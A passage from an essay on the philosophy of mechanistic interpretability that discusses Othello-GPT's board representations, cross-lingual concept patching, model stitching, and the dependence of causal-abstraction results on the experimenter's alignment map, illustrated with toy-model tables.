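Without an edit, the average number of errors was 2.72. The new edit was also much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues just added a multiple of the "mine" direction at every layer.

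To see why the labels affect the format, suppose one unit is +1 when a disc is mine and −1 when it is yours, and another is +1 when the current player is black and −1 when that player is white.

| Ownership unit | Player unit | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (black) | black |
| −1 (yours) | +1 (black) | white |
| +1 (mine) | −1 (white) | white |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (white) | black |

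The first unit alone gives ownership, so ownership has a direction. A disc is black when the two units have the same sign. If we plot the four cases as the corners of a square, the black cases are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the white ones. A probe therefore has to do something like multiply the units to recover the colour. The activations are the same whether we read ownership or colour from them, so whether we call their format linear depends only on which content we read.

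We therefore can't identify a representation's format before its content. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a unit proportional to the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that the unit represents distance non-linearly or that it represents squared distance linearly. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

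In the Othello case, "mine" is a better label than "black". Flipping one disc doesn't decide between the labels, because a disc that changes from mine to yours also changes colour. But if we reverse the colour of every disc and also whose turn it is, every disc keeps its owner and the legal moves stay the same. Ownership alone determines the legal moves, so Yablo's proportionality favours "mine". The mechanism does too, since Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's. Egan could still allow "black" in a gloss for spectators who follow the game by colour, but she requires the system to use what the gloss mentions, which favours "mine".

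The model also has a direction for discs that the latest move has flipped. Nanda and colleagues subtracted this direction for one flipped disc, and the model then mostly chose moves as if the disc had not been flipped, averaging 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit. An experimenter can therefore change which player the model treats as a disc's owner by adding to the ownership direction or by subtracting the flip direction. The flip direction is less reliable, but it shows that one network can encode overlapping information about a disc in more than one place.

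Later work has mostly confirmed that the activations carry information about the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also used ownership labels, and the accuracy of its linear probes rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features. Probes and feature comparisons show what information the activations carry, but the edits are needed to test whether the model uses it.

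How the model uses the board is less settled. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the model first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler methods may be enough when few empty squares are left. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the board still had a causal effect on the model's moves even where it may not have been needed. The board may also be hard to find without labels. A research report cited in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) found only 9 of 180 board features with sparse autoencoders.

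### Moving a concept between languages

Another design is meant to keep the content and change how it is expressed. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used pairs of translation prompts that differed in both language and concept. One prompt asked for a translation from German into Italian, and the other from French into Chinese. The German word might mean "book" and the French word "lemon". The researchers copied the activation at the last word of the German–Italian prompt into the French–Chinese prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded the probability of each concept in each language.

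The model's answer shows whether the patch changed the concept, the output language, both or neither. If the model writes "lemon" in Chinese, the patch has changed neither. If it writes "book" in Italian, both have changed. The informative answer is "book" in Chinese, because then only the concept has changed. The experiment used 200 pairs of prompts with 41 source concepts. The researchers concluded that these models have "language-agnostic concept representations", a phrase from the paper's full title. To check at which layers the concept could be read out, they also copied the German–Italian activations into a prompt for repeating a word, and the results agreed.

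The same content is encoded differently in the text of each language, but the patch's success is evidence that the model's internal encoding does not change between languages. The patch works only if the layers that produce the Chinese word can use an activation from a German–Italian prompt. The simplest explanation is that the prompts share an encoding for the concept. If each language had its own encoding and the later layers could use only the one that matched the prompt, the patch would fail.

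Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, also looked for something common to several languages. They took English sentences such as "We must carefully observe the rules", translated each into six languages, and averaged the activations of the translations. The average should keep the meaning and lose much of the wording. They then removed this component from the English sentence's activation. If **x** is the activation and **t** is the average, what remains is

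**x** − (**x**·**t** / |**t**|²) **t**.

In the model DeepSeek-V3, sentences with the same meaning normally have similar activations in the central layers, even when their wording differs. When Acevedo and colleagues removed the average activation for a meaning, that similarity fell greatly. But the similarity between "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars", which share a grammatical pattern but not a meaning, hardly changed. The effect in the other direction was larger, when they removed the average for a grammatical pattern and measured the similarity between sentences with the same meaning. They therefore claim only a partial separation of meaning and grammar. Because they measured similarities between activations, their results also don't show whether the model uses the removed components to choose its words.

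They use "syntax" to mean the grammar of a sentence, so they have not separated syntax from content in the sense of the old argument, although their paper's title could give that impression. A model that encodes the grammar of its input represents that grammar, if it represents anything, so both of their averages are about content in the philosophical sense. In the old argument, syntax is the activation itself, and removing either average changes the activation.

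To change the internal encoding and keep the content, an experimenter also has to change the later layers. For example, in both Solinsky and Pakhomov's rewritten vectors and Schiffman's three small networks, the output stays the same because the later layers change along with the encoding. Content then describes what the networks have in common, as it did for the toy model with opposite signs, but Egan can say that a shared mathematical function explains the same pattern.

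### A new reader for an old activation

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, which produces a *base model*, and then to act as an assistant. This second phase, *post-training*, includes imitating example dialogues. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training. Two checkpoints of one model have layers of the same size, so a researcher can run the early layers of one and pass their output to the late layers of the other, a technique called *model stitching*.

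In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or only how the model turns its representations into answers. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were by people or by AI. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and they often ranked human texts as *more* likely to be by an AI. He measured the answers with *d′*, which is the average evidence for "AI" on AI texts minus the average on human texts, divided by the spread within each kind. A value of 0 means that the answers don't separate the two kinds of text, and a negative value means that they rank human texts as more likely to be by an AI. On average, post-training lowered *d′* by 0.34.

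If the early layers wrote the representation and the late layers read it, we would expect this change to be in the late layers. But in the two models with available intermediate checkpoints, stitching suggested that it was in the early layers. This is because the text comes first in the prompt, then the question, then the answer, so the states at the question can draw on the states at the text from the first layers onward. The early layers at the question's positions therefore also read the text's activations.

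Activation patching between the checkpoints supported this. From the middle layers on, Laubrock could transfer the change in the answers by exchanging the states at the positions after the text, but not by exchanging the states of the text itself. The two checkpoints don't compute identical states for the text, but in those layers the differences didn't contribute to the change. This is close to the case in which the activation stays the same and the reader changes. The match is weaker in the lower layers, where the text's own states contributed in one of the two models.

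Post-training had the opposite effect on judging whether statements containing words like "not" were true. Probes decoded the truth of these statements at or near maximum accuracy in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training fixed this. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the training data. The answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, while the probes of the texts changed little.

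The toy model gives a simpler version of the philosophical problem. If we keep the activation (0, 2) after "The keys" and reverse the weights that read it, the probability of "are" drops to 0.12. We could say that the state still means "plural" and the later layers misread it. We could also say that it now means "singular", because the rest of the network treats it that way. A theory that fixes content entirely by present use seems to require the second answer, and it implies that a system cannot consistently misread a state.

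The phrase "represented but misread" therefore assumes that content has some source other than its current reader. For Laubrock's probes, that source is the correlation between the model's states and the text's author. This correlation would not be enough by Harding's criteria, because a model that never uses the information in its answer doesn't represent it for that task. Answers that rank texts the wrong way round also don't show that the model reads the right information backwards. The model may rely on another cue that points the wrong way, such as the references to personal experience that mislead human judges.

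Dretske's theory allows for misreading, because a state can keep the function it acquired through earlier learning even after its reader changes. But the theory then needs a rule about which learning counts. If training reverses the weights and the model uses them successfully for a million new sentences, the state will at some point acquire a new function, and the activation does not show when. Yetman's upside-down map seems to be a clear case of misreading only because the map had an established use before anyone turned it upside down.

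The argument from syntax still holds when the reader changes, because it already counts the weights, along with the activation, as part of the form. The third position is also consistent with the result, because an experimenter who wants to change a state's content and see what follows has to keep the reader fixed.

### The same activation and the same reader

None of these experiments changes what an activation represents while leaving both the activation and whatever reads it unchanged, and no edit to an activation could. Othello gives an unusually simple example of a change that would do this.

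Suppose two programmers each write a program that plays random legal games of Othello and lists the moves. One program draws the board with A1 at the top left, and the other draws it with A1 at the bottom right. Rotating the board by 180 degrees changes neither the starting position nor the rules, so any list of moves from one program could have come from the other. Suppose they happen to produce the same 20 million games. Networks trained on the two files from the same initial weights would end up with the same final weights, so every edit in the tables above would give the same result in both. But if the network's "mine" state for A1 is about a disc in a particular corner, it is about the top-left disc in one case and the bottom-right disc in the other.

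Those who think that only form has effects will say that this comparison is the one that matters, because the content changes by itself and the output stays the same. This is a good argument about the corner of the board, but it is much weaker for content that both networks share, such as *the square that the lists call A1 holds one of the current player's discs*. The programmers can't make the two networks differ in that content without changing the lists, and every result from Othello-GPT makes sense if that is what the states represent. To extend the argument to the shared content, its defenders would need another pair of networks that have the same activations, weights and lists of moves but differ in that content.

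Egan would say that the two programmers have given one mechanism two glosses. A theory of the network need not mention either corner, and a researcher who wants to explain its moves can just say "A1". On her view, no experiment could determine which corner the network represents, because there is nothing further to find out.

The interventionist has to treat the two contents differently. Changing the corner doesn't change the output, so at least this change to the wide content makes no difference. The shared content can't vary while the activation, the weights and the history stay fixed, and demanding that it do so makes every intervention on it fat-handed. If Woodward was right to drop that demand, the lack of an experiment that varies the shared content alone is no evidence against it, and the edits to the board are the kind of test it has to pass. But those edits give no evidence that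 the content contributes anything beyond the numbers that determine it.

Someone who holds that content is information could look for a difference in training instead. The states in one network carry information about the top-left corner and those in the other about the bottom-right, but neither fact affected gradient descent, because both networks were trained on the same lists. To vary information that did affect training, the programmers would have to change which moves appear together in the lists, and training on the new lists would produce different weights.

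## How far the result depends on the experimenter's mapping

Before researchers can patch a variable such as "number" or "the disc on A1", they have to decide which part of the activation counts as that variable. They record this decision in a function called an *alignment map*. The map for the toy model turned the values of two units into positions along two diagonals, and the map for the network that judged pairs of objects was a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, any algorithm can be matched to any network that meets a few mild conditions. A perfect match between the effects of patches and the algorithm's predictions is therefore weak evidence until we know which maps the experimenters allowed.

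### A map for every algorithm

The theorem has five conditions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them all in some order. Texts and digital images are countable.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough units and layers to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
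- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Sutter and colleagues build the map by replacing each activation that a layer can produce with a new list of numbers of the same length. They choose the lists so that no two have the same number in the same position. The number in any one position then identifies the whole activation and the input that produced it, so it also determines the value of any variable computed from that input.

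A patch replaces one number in a code with the corresponding number from another run. The mixed code usually doesn't match any activation the layer produces on its own, so the map can translate it into any activation not already assigned to another code. Sutter and colleagues pick one that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires.

We can do this with the toy model, whose two-unit layer meets the conditions. Consider a perverse algorithm that first checks whether the noun is living. For "key" and "children", it outputs "are" if the noun is living and "is" if it is lifeless. For "keys" and "child", it does the opposite. It gets all four phrases right, but it also implies that making "The key" living would change the verb to "are". When we patched the living/lifeless position from "The child" into "The key", the probability of "are" stayed at 0.12.

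Now the code for "The key" is (1, 1), for "The keys" (2, 2), for "The child" (3, 3) and for "The children" (4, 4). The first number stands for "lifeless" if it is 1 or 2 and "living" if it is 3 or 4. The second number is the spare.

| Phrase | Source of the first number | Code | Activation we assign | Probability of "are" | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key | no patch | (1, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0.12 | is |
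| The key | The keys | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0.12 | is |
| The key | The child | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.88 | are |
| The keys | no patch | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.88 | are |
| The keys | The child | (3, 2) | (1, −3) | 0.12 | is |

The model now matches the perverse algorithm every time, and we could fill in the other patches the same way. But we assigned (1, 1) to the code (3, 1) only because the algorithm required "are" and (1, 1) has a positive sum, so the map contains the answers. Sutter and colleagues compare their construction to extreme overfitting.

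The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made arguments of this kind, claiming that almost any physical object carries out any computation if the mapping is loose enough. Geiger and colleagues explain that many people expected to avoid this result by requiring the mapping to preserve causes and effects. The theorem suggests that this requirement isn't enough, at least for patches that copy values from other runs, the kind experimenters mostly use.

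The theorem counts against descriptions of form as much as descriptions of content. If we replaced "living" in the perverse algorithm with a meaningless mark, the match would be just as good. So someone who thinks that only form has effects can't use the theorem to dismiss content alone, because the same argument would dismiss any algorithm above the level of raw arithmetic. The theorem also raises a difficulty for Egan, who needs an objective fact about which function a mechanism computes. She could answer that her realization function groups states by how the mechanism processes them, while these codes ignore the processing.

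### Perfect scores on untrained models

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on language models from the Pythia family. They used texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They scored each map by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

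Non-linear maps scored 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. These models don't even meet the theorem's fifth condition. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the earlier ones. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

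Non-linear maps didn't always succeed. On the same/different task, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm whose intermediate variable simply copies the first object. By the theorem, a perfect map should exist, but their maps scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When they trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. They concluded that the required map was probably too complicated for the network they used to learn it. The same kind of map scored over 80% when they matched the usual same/different algorithm to an untrained network.

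### Swapping "same" and "different"

Even with the right map, we still have to say what the variables mean. In the same/different circuit, the middle variables *B*₁ and *B*₂ each record whether a pair of objects matches, and the answer is "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal. The table gives the answer for every setting of the two variables, with two descriptions of each setting.

| *B*₁ | *B*₂ | If 1 means "same" | If 1 means "different" | Answer |
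|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | different, different | same, same | yes |
| 0 | 1 | different, same | same, different | no |
| 1 | 0 | same, different | different, same | no |
| 1 | 1 | same, same | different, different | yes |

Both readings predict the right answer in every row, because *B*₁ = *B*₂ exactly when 1 − *B*₁ = 1 − *B*₂. More patches to the middle variables can't distinguish the two readings, since the table already covers every case. Swapping the labels on only one variable would give the wrong answer in every row, so the two variables must use the same convention, but the output doesn't determine which one.

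The inputs that produce each value settle that, and researchers can check which inputs those are by changing one of the faces and observing *B*₂. This is also an intervention, but it acts on the causes of the state instead of the state itself.

The result still depends on what the inputs mean. If 1 stands for a smile on both *A*₃ and *A*₄, or for a frown on both, *B*₂ = 1 means the faces match. If 1 stands for a smile on *A*₃ and a frown on *A*₄, it means they differ. Nothing inside the circuit determines whether the two inputs use the same code. The link to the inputs also doesn't rule out other properties that always accompanied the intended one. If every smiling face in the study had an open mouth, *B*₂ might be about mouths, and the researchers would have to think of that possibility before they could test it with new pictures.

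Relabelling works only where the rule that reads the variables has a symmetry. The rule for choosing between "is" and "are" has no such symmetry, because if we called a positive sum "singular", we would predict the wrong verb. In the case of the two Othello programmers, the symmetry extends to the inputs, so we can't use the link to the inputs to determine which corner a state is about.

### Patches that succeed for the wrong reason

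Even a simple linear map can mislead. Sutter and colleagues describe work by Makelov, Lange and colleagues, first released in 2023, on "interpretability illusions", in which changing a *subspace* (a direction or set of directions) alters the model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the feature the researchers were looking for. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) trace the effect to the combination of a part of the activation that has no effect on behaviour and a "dormant" part that could affect behaviour but never varies across inputs.

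This can happen if the toy model has two more units. Unit *d* is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but it doesn't affect any later layer. Unit *q* is 0 for every input, but if it changed, the later layers would add 4*q* to the margin. The diagonal across *d* and *q* then looks like a number direction.

| Intervention on "The key" | *d* | *q* | Margin | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
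| None | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Patch *d* from "The keys" | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Patch *q* from "The keys" | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Patch the position along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Ablate the diagonal | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Patching and ablating this diagonal give exactly the same probabilities as patching and ablating the direction the model actually uses for grammatical number, even though the diagonal plays no part when the model ordinarily predicts a verb. Ablating the diagonal fails Harding's standard for erasure, because a probe can still decode grammatical number from *x* + *y* afterward. Losing that information therefore can't be why the model no longer predicts one verb form over the other.

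According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causality. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the paper it answers. The toy case supports the point about definitions. By Woodward's test, the diagonal is causally relevant to the verb, because some intervention on it changes the verb. Someone who only wanted to control the model could use the diagonal. But its causal relevance doesn't explain why the model outputs "are" after "The keys", when nothing reads *d* and *q* is 0.

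The patch works by setting *q* to 1, a value it never has in an ordinary run. Grant and colleagues call such states *divergent* and show that patching often produces them. For example, "The keys" and "The children" have the activations (0, 2) and (2, 0), both at a distance of 2 from the centre of the plane. Combining the first number from "The children" with the second from "The keys" gives (2, 2), at a distance of 2.83. No input produces this activation, and patching it in raises the probability of "are" from 0.88 to 0.98, though both subjects were already plural. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of individual coordinates must produce some activations outside the region that natural inputs occupy, unless that region is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. They also found divergence in practice with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and a learned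 linear map.

They consider a divergence harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. If *W* is the matrix of weights that reads the activation **h**, and **v** is the divergence, this is the case when

*W*(**h** + **v**) = *W***h**.

For example, adding (3, −3) to a toy activation leaves *x* + *y* unchanged. A divergence is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the expected behaviour, or if it changes some behaviour that the researchers did not test. The same divergence can be harmful for some claims but not others. Suppose the model also used *x* − *y* to choose between "which" and "who". Adding (3, −3) to "The key" would give (1, −3), which still leads to "is" but now also leads to "who", and researchers who tested only verbs would not notice the change.

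Sutter and colleagues' proof depends on mapping mixed codes to activations outside the natural ones, so requiring patched activations to stay close to natural ones would block this construction. When Grant and colleagues trained a map for a seven-billion-parameter language model, they added a penalty for this kind of divergence. They report that the penalty reduced divergence without changing accuracy.

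A strict ban on divergence would also exclude some of the best evidence, such as Li and colleagues' successful edits to Othello boards that no legal game can reach. Each edit had to produce a whole set of correct moves, which a stray pathway would be unlikely to do across many boards. An accidental effect can easily look like a success in a test where the only possible answers are "is" and "are".

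### What an erasure removes besides its target

We can calculate how much an erasure damages information stored along an overlapping direction. If the direction for another property makes an angle θ with the direction we erase, a difference of 1 along that other direction shrinks to

1 − cos²θ.

When the directions are at right angles, as in the toy model, the difference stays at 1. It falls to 0.75 at 60 degrees and to 0.5 at 45 degrees. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if a model uses separate directions for more than 512 properties, some of those directions cannot be at right angles.

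The choice of examples can cause the same problem. Suppose researchers look for the toy model's number direction using only "The key" and "The children", with the activations (−2, 0) and (2, 0). These differ only in the first unit, so a probe will pick out that unit. Setting it to 0 gives (0, 0) for both phrases and a probability of 0.50 for "are", which looks like perfect erasure of number. The edit also sets *x* − *y* to 0, which erases whether the noun is living, and it leaves "The keys" at (0, 2), where the probability of "are" is still 0.88. A control probe for living things couldn't have revealed the problem, because the living noun in the two examples was also the plural one.

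Neuroscientists face a more severe form of this problem. Mace's *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* discusses *engrams*, the changes that learning makes in the brain and that later make recall possible. Depending on the model, engrams are located in molecules, in the connections between neurons, or in groups of neurons. Experimenters can't alter one of these while holding the others fixed, so when an animal fails to remember something after an intervention, the failure may not show which candidate held the memory. Mace calls this problem *vehicle disjunctivism*. She distinguishes it from *vehicle indefinity*, the problem that even a single candidate has no clear boundaries. For instance, the limits of a group of neurons often reflect the precision of the instrument that recorded or stimulated it.

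Artificial networks largely avoid the first problem, because researchers can change one number in a layer and keep the rest fixed. Indefinity remains, because researchers still have to choose between alignment maps. Mace thinks such problems are a good reason to be pragmatic about vehicles. Such pragmatism is one of the two positions into which she and Roskies predicted Egan's view would collapse. When a reader asked what the word "representation" adds to a description of causes and functions, Mace agreed that the causal organisation provides much of the explanation. She thinks the word helps researchers connect that organisation with things outside the system.

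### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to accept only linear maps, such as rotations. One reason is that each unit in a typical layer first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction.

Sutter and colleagues tested linear maps on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task uses three pairs of objects. Let *a*, *b* and *c* mean that the first, second and third pairs match. The network should answer "true" if *b* holds and at least one of *a* and *c* holds. Two algorithms with different intermediate variables can do this. One computes "*a* and *b*" and "*b* and *c*", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "*a* or *c*", then checks whether both that and *b* are true. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm, using patches as well as ordinary inputs, and then looked for both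 algorithms in both networks. The table shows the scores at the layer where the training had placed the intermediate variables.

| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, that algorithm | Linear map, the other algorithm | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | near perfect | about 75% | almost no difference between the two |
| *b* and (*a* or *c*) | near perfect | about 65% | perfect for both |

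Tests with linear maps identified the right algorithm, but tests with non-linear maps could not distinguish the two algorithms. This is good evidence for restricting the maps to linear ones, although training had put the variables on separate units, where they would be easy to find with a linear map.

A linear map may not work for every network. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's size. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one line, and no linear map can separate them. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear format in a large pretrained language model, but researchers disagree about what counts as linear. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter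 and colleagues cite as a non-linear representation and Geiger and colleagues treat as a linear one with more than one dimension.

Allowing only linear maps also doesn't remove every problem. The false number direction across *d* and *q* is linear, and so is the change from 1 to 0 that swaps "same" and "different". Researchers who accept only linear maps also can't use their results to show that networks encode things linearly. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the Pythia results favour linear encoding, because linear maps improved as the model learned the task, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally.

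### Starting from a theory of content

Another remedy is to decide on independent grounds which states have which contents, then reject any map that conflicts with that decision. Geiger and colleagues mention this option and point out that it needs more than an interventionist account of explanation. By interventionist standards, even a gerrymandered map is faultless, because researchers can learn from it exactly how to control the network.

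Such a restriction, if based on Dretske's theory, would rule out content in an untrained model even when the score is 100%, because a model with no learning history has no states that have acquired the function of indicating anything. It would also count against the perverse map of the toy model, because training gave *x* + *y* its role in choosing the verb and gave no role to our codes. Activations such as (1, −3) never occurred in training.

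But this remedy requires us to choose a theory first, and Egan and Schweizer would deny that the independent facts it needs exist. Also, if the theory supplies the content, patching can only test whether the network uses a state whose content we have already worked out. That test is still useful, but it can't distinguish between contents that training never separated.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

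Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept many maps as genuine implementations and then ask which of them explain anything. They point out that, besides explaining the behaviour we have observed, we usually want to know what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs and how it will change with further training.

Suppose a child can do the same/different task with shapes and faces. If she uses the circuit with *B*₁ and *B*₂, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also be able to do the task with shapes and arrows. If she fails, we should conclude that *B*₂ represents sameness only within some limited domain. We can use such predictions to help decide how general a content is.

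The perfect scores on untrained models depended on using the same people's names in the texts that trained the map and the texts that tested it. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with completely different names in the test, they could no longer find a successful map for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map still did fairly well.

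However, testing on new inputs of the same kind is not always enough. In the experiment with three pairs, the objects were random lists of numbers, so the test inputs were new, yet non-linear maps scored perfectly for the wrong algorithm. The inputs have to be new in a relevant respect, and there is no general rule for deciding which respects are relevant. A new set of names is an obvious choice for one task, but there is no equivalent for random lists of numbers.

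Huang and colleagues (2025) offer more practical evidence, summarised by Geiger and colleagues. They used linear maps to find causal variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used. Since Huang and colleagues allowed only linear maps, their result doesn't show that prediction alone would rule out a bad non-linear map.

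We also can't use prediction to choose between labels that work equally well everywhere. If we swap "same" and "different" on both middle variables, the new labels fit the circuit's answers about arrows as well as the old ones did.

Predicting what a network will learn is even harder. Suppose we train the toy model's later layers on one more sentence, "The key are", using the same learning rule and step size as before. We might expect "are" to become more likely after the other singular subject too, because the model represents both subjects as singular.

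| Phrase | Probability of "are" before | Probability of "are" after |
|---|---|---|
| The key | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| The child | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The keys | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The children | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The verb after "The child" stays the same, and the verb after "The children" changes to "is". "The key" and "The children" both depend on the first unit, so a correction to one affects the other. The perverse algorithm put these two nouns in the same group, so on this point it predicts what the model learns better than the number direction does.
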